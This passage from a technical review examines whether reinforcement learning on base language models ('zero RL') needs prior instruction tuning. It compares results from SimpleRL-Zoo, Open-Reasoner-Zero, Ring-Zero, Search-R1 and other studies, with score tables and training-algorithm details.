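V3-Base is far larger than most open models, so its success might not carry over to them. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied zero RL to ten base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 8,000 GSM8K and MATH problems of a difficulty suited to that model, sampling eight answers per problem and rewarding only correct ones. The table gives scores before and after training for seven of the ten models. The AIME scores are averages over 32 attempts per problem.

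| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.2% → 75.0% | 4.2% → 15.8% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 13.5% → 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% → 79.2% | 13.6% → 23.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% | 16.1% → 25.1% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 28.4% → 78.5% | 19.4% → 39.6% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 11.5% → 16.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.6% → 92.0% | 43.6% → 70.6% | 0.5% → 13.1% | 17.4% → 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.7% → 49.5% | 15.8% → 34.4% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 9.6% → 14.4% |
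| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2% → 91.7% | 64.6% → 78.2% | 0.3% → 15.6% | 21.3% → 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.9% → 95.9% | 68.6% → 82.4% | 4.5% → 27.2% | 24.6% → 31.2% |

All ten models improved on average across the mathematics tests. Most became reliable on school problems, and the stronger ones also became reliable on MATH-500, but none was close to reliable on AIME. So zero RL can improve many base models, but this small recipe doesn't make their reasoning reliable on hard problems.

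How much zero RL seems to add depends heavily on the base model's measured starting score. Zeng and colleagues' starting score for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 is almost twice Yue and colleagues', but the scores after zero RL are close, at 78.2% for Zeng and colleagues and 76.3% for the version that Yue and colleagues trained themselves. The gain is therefore 14 points in the first study and 42 in the second, and much of the larger gain probably comes from format and sampling.

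Other changes are harder to attribute to format. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the kinds of reasoning in each response. The share of Mistral-Small-24B's responses that showed behaviours such as verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50% during training. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B already showed these behaviours before training and changed little.

Mistral-Small-24B also gained coverage. On AIME 2024 and AMC23 combined, its pass@k after training was 13 to 30 points above the base model's at every $k$ up to 128. In contrast, Yue and colleagues found that base Qwen and Llama models usually caught up with their trained versions by $k = 128$. A lead as large as Mistral's is unlikely to be noise, even though the two benchmarks contain only 70 problems in total. A plausible explanation is that Mistral-Small-24B almost never checked its work before training, so training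 had more to add than it did in the Qwen models.

IFEval scores also improved for every model, by 3 to 9 points. But the best score was only 31.2%, so a model that solves 96% of school mathematics problems can still fail to follow more than two thirds of these prompts.

### Where zero RL broke down

Despite its score on GSM8K, Mistral-7B often ran into the length limit during evaluation, and when Zeng and colleagues read its responses, they found incoherent text in a mixture of languages. Its responses became longer, but it did not check its work or backtrack more often. Training on harder problems, from the top three difficulty levels of MATH, made things worse. The model rarely earned a reward, and its responses grew longer while its accuracy did not improve. This is expected, since most groups would contain no right answer.

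Llama-3.1-8B failed for a different reason. Zeng and colleagues tried a stricter reward, which gave −1 to any response that didn't put its final answer in a box. Llama's responses quickly became longer, its accuracy didn't improve, and training collapsed. If, for example, two of eight answers are right but unboxed, two are wrong but boxed, and four are wrong and unboxed, the boxed answers get a reward of 0 and the rest get −1. The wrong boxed answers then have an advantage of +1.73 and the right answers have −0.58, so the update discourages the only correct reasoning in the group.

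This is some of the best evidence for the cost claim, because the trouble began with a base model that followed formats poorly. An instruct model would probably have boxed most of its answers from the start. But Llama trained successfully once Zeng and colleagues dropped the format rule. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which followed the rule from the start, did worse later in training when they kept it.

Prompts caused similar problems. Four of the weaker models, including Llama-3.1-8B, tended to produce irrelevant text when the prompt used a chat format and asked for a boxed answer, so Zeng and colleagues gave them a plain question followed by "Let's think step by step". *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared a short prompt with a long one that described how to reason. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned more with the short prompt, while Qwen2.5-7B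 did about equally well with either. A weak base model seems to need a simple task format, which is easier to provide than instruction tuning.

### Longer training from one base model

Several groups applied zero RL to Qwen2.5-32B, so their results suggest what more training can do for a single base model.

| | Training problems | AIME 2024 after training |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | about 8,000 | 27.2% |
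| STILL-3-Zero | 90,000 | 37.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 129,000 | 48.1% |

Chen, Min and colleagues trained STILL-3-Zero from a base model that scored 2.1% before training. Early in training, the model often produced long stretches of repetition or gibberish. They first limited the context to 8,000 tokens so that these outputs ended sooner, and later raised the limit to 20,000. About a tenth of the base model's responses already contained words associated with checking or reconsidering, and this share grew during training. Accuracy was still rising when they stopped.

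Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, rewarded only correct answers and used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward from the text so far. Write $V(s_t)$ for its prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ for any reward given at that token. The advantage of the token is

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

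Hu and colleagues found that setting both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1 worked best. The intermediate predictions then cancel, which leaves

$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t),$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Unlike GRPO, this gives a signal even when all the answers to a problem are wrong, because wrong answers lose probability wherever the network expected success. But training still has no right answer to reinforce. Hu and colleagues accordingly removed problems that a language model never solved in a preliminary test.

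Their prompt was similar to DeepSeek's, with the opening reasoning tag already in place. The base model often gave well-formed responses from the start, and soon almost always did, without a format reward. Llama-3.1-8B behaved differently, so base models vary in how much help they need with format.

The trained model scored 92.2% on MATH-500 and 36.0% on AIME 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, it scored 74.4%, compared with 55.1% for the base model and 69.2% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Results depended heavily on model size. On AIME 2024, the same approach scored 17.9% with 7 billion parameters and 3.5% with 1.5 billion.

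None of the three versions in the table solved most AIME problems. Lack of instruction tuning probably doesn't explain this, since Li and colleagues brought the same base model to 77.7% on AIME 2025 by supervised training alone. Zero RL has to find good reasoning among the model's own attempts, and a base model of this strength seems to improve more by imitating a better model.

### Newer and larger base models

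In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the strongest zero-RL result so far. They started from Ling-2.5-1T-Base, which has a trillion parameters, and used much the same approach as DeepSeek, with 16 outputs per question and rewards for accuracy and format. They raised the limit on response length in steps from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. After this first stage, the model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026, averaged over 64 attempts per problem. A base model with 104 billion parameters reached 65.3%.

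The plain version of zero RL again produced long, repetitive chains that were hard to read. To address this, Tang and colleagues sampled several solutions to each problem from the trained model, kept the shortest correct one and had the model cut any redundant parts. They then fine-tuned the original base model on these solutions and ran more reinforcement learning, which raised the AIME 2026 score to 92.5%. Most of the released models they compared it with scored between about 95% and 98%.

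A language model compared the chains of thought on 90 AIME problems and usually rated the finished model's as easier to follow than those of four released models. Developers can therefore improve readability without general instruction data, at least in mathematics and as rated by a language model.

In tests with the 104-billion-parameter model, removing the KL penalty eventually made the reward crash. Small numerical differences between the software that generated the answers and the software that computed the updates also made training collapse within about 800 steps, until Tang and colleagues changed how they calculated $\rho_i$. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results without a KL penalty. Some of zero RL's instability therefore seems to come from the training system, and instruction tuning wouldn't obviously fix it.

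Zero RL can also work very early in pretraining. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to intermediate checkpoints. At the checkpoint after 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, though some runs from checkpoints this early failed solely because of the random seed. Coverage at $k = 32$ also rose, as it did for Mistral-Small-24B.

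Reinforcement learning helped less on the harder MATH problems. Increasing the model's size to four billion parameters didn't make the gains larger, but adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning data to pretraining did. This suggests that a lack of relevant knowledge had limited the gains. But the pretraining data also included FLAN, a collection of instruction data, so these checkpoints had been trained on instructions too.

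### Zero RL for chat and writing

R1-Zero's narrowness could come from the problems it was trained on, since DeepSeek used only tasks with checkable answers. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent (2025), a different group from the SimpleRL-Zoo team, added chat and writing. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on about 304,000 mathematics and science problems and 36,000 prompts from real user conversations. For the conversation prompts, a separate model trained to reflect human preferences scored each response from −5 to 5.

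The table compares the results with those of Qwen's own instruct versions, run with their long-reasoning mode turned off. Arena-Hard tests responses to difficult user requests, and WritingBench tests writing.

| | AIME 2024 | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, instruct | 29.1% | 79.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after zero RL | 46.0% | 86.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 31.7% | 86.3 | 7.2 |
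| Qwen3-14B-Base after zero RL | 59.7% | 89.3 | 8.5 |

The mix of tasks mattered. In a shorter run with the 8-billion-parameter model, training only on checkable problems gave 71.5 on Arena-Hard, and adding the conversation prompts raised this to 84.8 while barely changing the reasoning test results. When the team trained only on conversation prompts, responses grew longer without much real reasoning, because the scoring model gave longer responses higher scores, and the team stopped after about 150 steps. Even in the mixed runs, they had to penalise answers much longer than the reasoning before them.

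These models learned to reason and to respond well to users at the same time, which shows that the two kinds of training can happen together. They still had something like instruction tuning, because the conversation prompts and preference scores serve much of the same purpose. Zeng and colleagues at Tencent didn't report IFEval scores, though, and high scores for chat and writing don't guarantee that a model follows exact requirements.

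### Necessity, cost and usability

R1-Zero and the first stage of Ring-Zero refute the claim that instruction tuning is necessary. Both models solved most AIME problems on a single attempt, without any supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Their base models may well have seen instructions and answers during pretraining, but that would support only the weaker claim that a model needs some exposure to instructions, not that it needs a training stage devoted to them.

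Instruction tuning may still make reinforcement learning easier for weaker base models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B needed easier problems, simpler prompts and a less strict reward, and starting from instruct models might have avoided some of these adjustments. It is less clear whether this would also have led to better reasoning, since supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning lowered Mistral-Small-24B's final accuracy in the SimpleRL-Zoo experiments.

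The usability claim holds up best. Models trained only on checkable problems followed instructions poorly, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read. But the Tencent models suggest that developers can teach a model to respond well to users during reasoning training, so usability may not require instruction tuning first.

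## The same reasoning training from base and instruct starting points

Zero RL can make a base model reason reliably, but the same training might work better or faster when it starts from an instruct model. Few groups have run the matched comparisons that could test this, and most of those groups used fairly small models and short responses.

### Adding instruction tuning to one base model

The cleanest design adds instruction tuning to a single base model in measured amounts. In the SimpleRL-Zoo project, Zeng and colleagues did this with Mistral-Small-24B. They fine-tuned it on about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, and saved the model after 100 and 500 steps. Then they ran the same reinforcement learning on the base model and both fine-tuned versions.

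The fine-tuned versions started well ahead, but the run from the base model overtook them and finished with higher accuracy and longer responses. The version with 500 steps of fine-tuning had the lowest peak accuracy.

The fine-tuned versions also checked their work less, according to GPT-4o's labels. Verification, backtracking and enumeration (working through the possible cases) peaked at lower levels in the run that began with 100 steps of fine-tuning than in the run from the base model. In the run that began with 500 steps, verification and enumeration declined late in training.

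Short solutions rarely include checks or dead ends, so a model trained to imitate them probably writes fewer of both, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model writes.

Those solutions were all mathematics, so the experiment is more about imitating short solutions than about following instructions. A run in the paper's appendix tests instruction tuning more directly. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on OpenHermes-2.5, a widely used general instruction dataset, with 512 examples per step, then applied the same reinforcement learning as before. The table gives the best results within 100 reinforcement learning iterations.

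| Steps of instruction tuning | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 70.6% | 16.7% | 49.6% |
| 10 | 93.0% | 69.4% | 10.4% | 48.2% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 65.2% | 6.7% | 44.6% |
| 200 | 90.3% | 59.0% | 2.1% | 38.9% |
| 1,000 | 88.9% | 48.8% | 2.5% | 34.4% |
| 4,000 | 87.7% | 52.0% | 2.1% | 34.0% |

Training for ten steps, or about 5,000 examples, did little harm. The average score fell by five points after 20 steps and by more than 15 after 4,000 steps, which is about five passes through the data. The drop was much larger on hard problems, with scores falling by almost 19 points on MATH-500 compared with four on GSM8K. The drop on AIME is probably a little smaller than it looks, because the 16.7% score comes from a single run and the same model averaged 13.1% over 32 attempts.

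Zeng and colleagues gained about six points on average by sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8. So 20 steps of instruction tuning had about as much effect as an ordinary change to the training settings, and 200 steps or more had a much larger effect.

This is some of the most direct evidence against the claim that instruction tuning is necessary, because the model ended up reasoning worse when it was instruction-tuned first. Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning produces the largest gains when it starts from a base model with no supervised fine-tuning. One model and two datasets can't support a conclusion that broad. Mistral-Small-24B could already handle a chat prompt that asked for a boxed answer, so it had little to gain from instruction tuning. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B struggled with such prompts and might have benefited more.

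Neither dataset contained long reasoning traces, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that a cold start with such traces might avoid the problem. The appendix doesn't give scores from before reinforcement learning, so the general instruction data may have damaged what the model could already do, or only its capacity to improve.

### Released base and instruct models under identical training

In practice, most developers would download an instruct model instead of making their own. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base and instruct models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search engine. The model reasons, writes a query between two tags, receives three passages from Wikipedia, and can search again before it answers. It earns a reward only when its final answer exactly matches the reference. The training questions came from two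 datasets, and the test questions came from seven.

At 3 and 7 billion parameters, the instruct models started with higher rewards and learned faster than the base models, but the two kinds of model ended with "highly similar" training rewards. Jin and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning speeds up learning and that reinforcement learning closes the gap over time. During the first 100 steps, the 7-billion-parameter base model's responses became much shorter as it stopped writing filler. It started to search more often and earn much higher rewards only after that. It seems to have spent those first steps learning to control its output, which the instruct model could already do.

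Jin and colleagues used only instruct models for the comparison methods that rely on prompting alone, because base models "fail to follow instructions". Yet the base models needed no format reward in training.

The base and instruct models differed more in their test scores than in their training rewards. With PPO, the instruct model scored about two points higher at 3 billion parameters, but the base model scored almost five points higher at both 7 and 14 billion. With GRPO, the instruct model led by almost five points at 7 billion instead.

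The choice of algorithm changed the 7-billion-parameter base model's score by eight points, more than the choice of starting model changed any result. The GRPO result also depended on how many answers the model sampled per question. The base model scored 35.0% with five answers and 41.0% with one, a setting that reduces GRPO to a simpler algorithm. The instruct model scored 39.6% with five. A gap of a few points between base and instruct models in this study is therefore weak evidence that one is the better starting point.

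At 3 billion parameters, one difference did repeat under both algorithms. The base model did better on all three sets of simple factual questions, and the instruct model did better on all four sets that require combining several facts. A small base model may have more trouble planning a series of searches. If so, the trouble seems to go away in larger models, because the 14-billion-parameter base model beat its instruct version on all seven sets.

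Jin and colleagues also trained all three pairs to reason without a search engine. The base model ended up scoring half a point to two points higher in each pair. But the main experiments capped responses at 500 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about chains of thought thousands of tokens long.

*Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three pairs of models on a task with no single right answer. Each model received a personal question with some background, wrote down what the user probably wanted, and gave a tailored answer. A language model scored the answers against a list of points that mattered to that user.

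They report in the text that the instruct models led by about 2% on average, but their main results don't agree with this. The base model scored higher for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. For Gemma3-12B, the instruct model scored 57.9, while the base model scored 57.5 in the main results and 58.5 in two later tables. The two base scores differ because of one digit in one of the three component scores, which is probably a typing error. Either way, the two starting points finished about level. The instruct models again learned faster.

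The Qwen2.5-7B base model outscored its instruct version even before training, 41.6 to 38.3. This is surprising because the task depends so much on answering the user well, but the judge may not have penalised the faults that instruction tuning usually fixes.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct outperformed its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, when both were trained on chess with the same reinforcement learning. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report this comparison in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, but only as a training curve, without final test scores. They trained models to choose from a list of legal moves, and a specialist chess network rewarded each move according to the player's estimated chance of winning afterwards. Their main runs started from base models, and the best levelled off at 25–30% of test puzzles solved.

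The instruct model's advantage may come more from answering in the expected format than from knowing chess. Before any training, Hwang and colleagues asked several models which of two moves was better. The instruct models were right 52–54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The base models were right only 13–43% of the time, presumably because some of their answers contained no readable choice. When the task was to work out the position after a few moves, every model scored zero.

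Hwang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 1,000 reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 model before reinforcement learning. Qwen levelled off at about the same accuracy as without the traces, and Llama did worse. They suspect that pretraining gave the models too little knowledge of chess for either kind of training to build on.

Before choosing a starting point for an open scientific model, its developers made a similar comparison. They fine-tuned the base and instruct versions of a small model, both directly and after further pretraining. The results were similar in mathematics, and the instruct version had an advantage only in coding. The developers also worried that an instruct model's answers might vary too little for reinforcement learning to work well. On mathematics problems, the base model's next-token predictions were slightly more spread out (an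 entropy of 0.19 against 0.15), but the developers judged that adjusting the training settings could usually correct a difference of this size.

The table below gathers the final results. Scores are averages over each study's tests, out of 100.

| Training and model | Base start | Instruction-tuned start |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-Small-24B, short solutions first | higher (curves only) | lower |
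| Mathematics, Mistral-Small-24B, 4,000 steps of general instruction data first | 49.6 | 34.0 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 30.3 | 32.5 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 31.2 | 33.6 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-14B, PPO | 47.9 | 43.3 |
| Questions without search, Qwen2.5-3B | 22.9 | 22.4 |
| Questions without search, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 | 27.1 |
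| Questions without search, Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7 | 33.9 |
| Personal questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| Personal questions, Gemma3-12B | 57.5 or 58.5 | 57.9 |
| Personal questions, Mistral-Small-24B | 60.7 | 59.5 |
| Chess, Qwen2.5-7B | lower (curve only) | higher |
| Supervised fine-tuning, small model | similar | similar, better in coding |

None of the base models with final scores ended up far behind, as at least some should have if instruction tuning were necessary. The evidence better supports the claim that instruction tuning reduces the reasoning training needed, because the instruct models learned faster in both the search and the personal-question experiments. A developer who can download an instruct model gets that saving, but one who has only a base model would also have to count the training needed to instruction-tune it.

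### Runs that failed without a supervised start

Some groups have found that reinforcement learning fails without a supervised stage first. In *Cell-o1*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to match between 8 and 15 cells to the same number of cell types, given a list of the most active genes in each cell. The reward was 1 if every match was right, 0 if any was wrong, and −1 if the output broke the required format. The run that started from a purely pretrained model made no useful progress. The model kept making format errors and wrong matches, and its responses grew sharply longer.

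Fang and colleagues then added a cold start. They had OpenAI's o1 attempt about 10,000 of these puzzles, eight times each, and fine-tuned their model on 3,912 traces that were in the right format and entirely correct. Reinforcement learning worked after this, and the final model got every match right in 32.9% of the test puzzles, compared with 19.0% for o1.

A supervised start clearly mattered here, but general instruction tuning probably wouldn't have been enough. When Fang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training, it followed the required format in 94% of its outputs but solved none of the 1,095 test puzzles. It labelled 13.5% of the cells correctly, hardly better than random matching, which gets one cell right on average, or 12.5% in a puzzle with eight cells.

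Random matching solves an eight-cell puzzle completely only once in $8! = 40{,}320$ attempts. Reinforcement learning from this instruct model would therefore probably have fixed the remaining format errors and then stalled because it had no correct answers to reinforce. On Qu's toy task, an instruct model likewise made no progress until it had supervised training on examples of the task. A reward for each correctly labelled cell might have given the raw model something to learn from, but Fang and colleagues tried partial credit only after the cold start.

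Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, also call starting with supervised fine-tuning "essential", but for a model that had already learned to reason at length. They gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 a code interpreter and trained it with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The model hardly used the interpreter at first and soon stopped altogether. Fine-tuning it on examples of tool use solved this, but it then performed only about as well as a model that had started from an instruct model.

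Ordinary instruction tuning hadn't taught Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to reason well with tools. The model scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 when it reasoned in text alone, but only 17.9% with tools. Fine-tuning on about 3,000 complete records of real tool use raised the score with tools to 33.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 71%. When Yu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on artificial examples, in which tool calls replaced some steps of an ordinary chain of thought, that score fell to 4.4%.

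An instruct model can also stall when the problems are too hard for it. After the same fine-tuning on tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct earned an average reward of around zero and stopped improving, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 kept learning from the same problems. Yu and colleagues got the Qwen2.5 model learning again by choosing problems that matched its ability. If a base model had stalled in the same way, someone might easily have blamed its lack of instruction tuning.

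Yu and colleagues never started from a base model, so their results can't settle whether a base model needs instruction tuning. In both studies, what helped was training on the task itself, in the form the task required. Reinforcement learning needs occasional early successes, and general instruction tuning only sometimes produces them.

### Why a better start can lead to a worse finish

Instruct models usually score higher before reasoning training, but this doesn't guarantee that they will score higher afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that higher scores after supervised fine-tuning can precede worse results after reinforcement learning, and that coverage at large $k$ better predicts the outcome.

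The invented models A and B from the discussion of coverage show how this can happen. Model B, with a 0.9 chance on four of the ten problems and none on the rest, is more accurate than model A, with a 0.2 chance on every problem. But reinforcement learning needs groups with both right and wrong answers. With eight answers per problem, the chance of such a group for model A is

$$1 - 0.8^8 - 0.2^8 \approx 0.83.$$

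For model B, the chance that a group gives a useful signal is about 0.57 on the four problems it can solve and zero on the rest, which averages to 0.23. Model A therefore gets a useful signal from more than three times as many groups, even though it starts with the lower score.

Zeng and colleagues' experiment with short solutions fits this account, since the fine-tuned versions of Mistral-Small-24B scored higher than the base model before reinforcement learning but lower after it. But the researchers didn't report the fine-tuned versions' coverage before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether coverage would have predicted the result.

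In 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested published reasoning models under common conditions and found that base models trained with reinforcement learning often trailed instruct models. This doesn't show that the base model was a worse place to start, because the models had not had the same training. Research groups often apply reinforcement learning to a base model with a few thousand problems, while the company that releases an instruct model may have put far more data and computation into it. The finding is still a good reason to include the released instruct model in any comparison, since a small amount of reinforcement learning on a base model may not beat it.

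### Separating instruction following from extra knowledge

A released instruct model has usually learned more than how to follow requests. Instruction data often includes mathematics and code with worked solutions, so the model may do better after reasoning training simply because it has seen more of both. The developers of the scientific model guessed that its advantage in coding came from new programming skills learned during instruction tuning, whereas in other subjects the tuning had mostly brought out what the model had already learned in pretraining.

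This extra training should favour the instruct model, so it is more significant that the base models in the table mostly kept up. It also means that when the instruct model does better, as in chess or coding, the result isn't good evidence that following instructions helped.

To separate the two, researchers could take one base model and continue training four copies of it on equal amounts of different text:

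| | Mathematics and code | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Written as ordinary documents | copy 1 | copy 2 |
| Written as requests with responses | copy 3 | copy 4 |

Copies 1 and 3 would train on the same solutions, written as textbook pages for copy 1 and as answers to a user for copy 3. Copies 2 and 4 would also share their content. The researchers would then give all four copies, and the untouched base model, identical reinforcement learning on hard problems. Comparing the copies within each pair would show the effect of learning to answer requests, and comparing the two pairs would show the effect of extra mathematics and code.

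Each training run would have to continue until accuracy stopped rising, because after a short run a model that learns faster can look like one that would end up better. The response limit would have to be long enough for nearly all attempts to finish, and each starting point would need several runs, given how much Jin and colleagues' results varied with the algorithm. The researchers should also measure coverage and the share of readable answers before reinforcement learning starts.

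If instruction tuning is necessary for reliable reasoning, the copies trained on documents should stay unreliable however long the reasoning training lasts. If instruction tuning only makes that training faster, they should reach the same accuracy as the others, but later. If instruct models do better because of extra knowledge, copy 1 should do about as well as copy 3, and both should beat copy 4.

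Zeng and colleagues' run with general instruction data covers only a small part of this design. They compared the untouched base model with versions trained on requests and responses, but not with a version trained on the same material as ordinary text. The result suggests that instruction data can do harm, but it doesn't show whether the request format or the content of the responses was responsible.

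Finding a suitable base model could be the hardest part. The design assumes that the model hasn't already learned to answer requests, but developers often include questions with answers or instruction data in pretraining.

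## Instruction data already present in base models

R1-Zero and Ring-Zero learned to reason reliably without an instruction-tuning stage, but their base models may have learned to answer requests during pretraining. Developers deliberately add questions and answers to pretraining data, and the web now contains a lot of text written by chatbots. One explanation for the success of zero RL is that a model needs to learn to follow instructions first, and pretraining now teaches it to. Another is that a model mainly needs worked reasoning in its pretraining data, and picks up instruction following because so much worked reasoning is written as answers to questions.

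### Base models that already answer questions

DeepSeek has said that some web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, although it did not add them deliberately. The Qwen team deliberately included question-and-answer pairs from a chat model in Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models answer a question or just continue the text. They gave six models 500 MATH questions with no surrounding text and had GPT-4o-mini judge which of the two each response did. The three Qwen2.5 models answered every time. V3-Base answered least often, so they call it "a nearly pure base model". V3-Base answered more often when they put each question into the R1-Zero template, which presents it as part of a conversation.

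V3-Base may therefore have been trained on many chatbot answers without learning to treat a bare question as a request. This makes R1-Zero a better test than zero RL on Qwen2.5 of whether instruction tuning is necessary, because Qwen2.5's base models already behave somewhat like instruct models.

The text around a question can also greatly change a base model's score. The table shows results for two Qwen2.5-Math base models, with averages taken over five mathematics benchmarks. The models generated the most likely token at each step, up to a limit of 3,000 tokens.

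| | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 61.8% | 33.1% | 69.0% | 38.2% |
| Four solved examples first | 50.4% | 19.7% | 61.6% | 23.8% |
| Qwen's chat template | 33.0% | 24.2% | 50.6% | 26.5% |
| R1-Zero template | 21.2% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The larger Qwen model scored either 69% or 0% on MATH-500, depending on the prompt. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen trained these models on text that joined questions directly to their answers, with no template in between. They can't confirm this, but it would explain why the models do best when the prompt is just the question.

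A badly matched template also makes reinforcement learning look more powerful than it is. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of the three zero-example prompts. The runs started from very different scores, but with suitable training problems they all reached an average of about 40%. With Qwen's chat template, training only on GSM8K's school problems gave the best final result and nearly doubled accuracy on the harder tests. These easy problems probably taught the model little new mathematics, so training must mostly have restored an ability that the template had disrupted.

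### A newer comparison of base and post-trained models

In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between Qwen and Llama on a task outside mathematics. The model receives a news claim and some evidence, and must label the claim real, fake or ambiguous in a fixed format. Each score below is the average of 12 accuracy measures.

| | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1% | 63.6% |
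| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53.9% | 69.5% (instruct version), 1.3% (hybrid version) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 50.0% |

Llama's base version did far worse than random guessing among three labels, because it often gave no readable label. Qwen3-8B-Base followed the format well enough to come within three points of its post-trained version. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues call instruction tuning "non-negotiable" for reliable automated fact-checking, which is hard to reconcile with the Qwen result.

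The row of scores for Qwen3-8B-Base also appears in another of their tables under the name Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The Instruct model scored 55.5% in the main results and 55.8% on the following month's data, so the label in that other table is probably wrong.

This comparison is evidence about following a format, not about long reasoning, because Xu and colleagues limited responses to 128 tokens. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a reasoning model, scored 1.8% under that limit and 54.6% with 1,024 tokens. The limit may also explain why the hybrid version of Qwen3-30B-A3B failed, although Xu and colleagues suspect a mismatched prompt template.

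They suggest that Qwen3's pretraining data contains more structured reasoning than Llama's. It could just as well contain more instructions, and a test with such short responses can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Habits that separate Qwen from Llama

Better evidence comes from experiments that change what a model has seen and then apply the same reinforcement learning. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues did this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) with the base models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of the same training, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

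Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' responses: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked. In SimpleRL-Zoo, Zeng and colleagues adapted this method to label responses and also found that Qwen2.5 checked its work before training.

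To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular habits. When the habits included backtracking, Llama went on to match or exceed Qwen's performance. Solutions with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. But when the reasoning was empty or consisted of placeholder tokens, Llama stayed at about 30–35%, so learning to put something between a question and an answer was evidently not enough.

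Gandhi and colleagues then ran a more general version of the experiment with mathematical web pages, which they sorted into one set that displayed the four habits and another that mostly lacked them. They used Qwen2.5-32B to rewrite both sets as questions followed by thoughts and answers, then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of one set or the other. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model trained on pages with the habits performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved only a little.

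This is some of the best evidence that worked reasoning matters more than instruction following. Both versions of Llama were trained on the same question-and-answer format and the same amount of mathematical text, so neither can explain the difference between them. But the experiment doesn't show that a model can reason without that format, because both versions were trained on it. It also covers only one small model and one game, which needs much shorter reasoning than AIME.

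Self-reflection isn't always useful. Liu and colleagues found that V3-Base already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

### Adding different data to Llama

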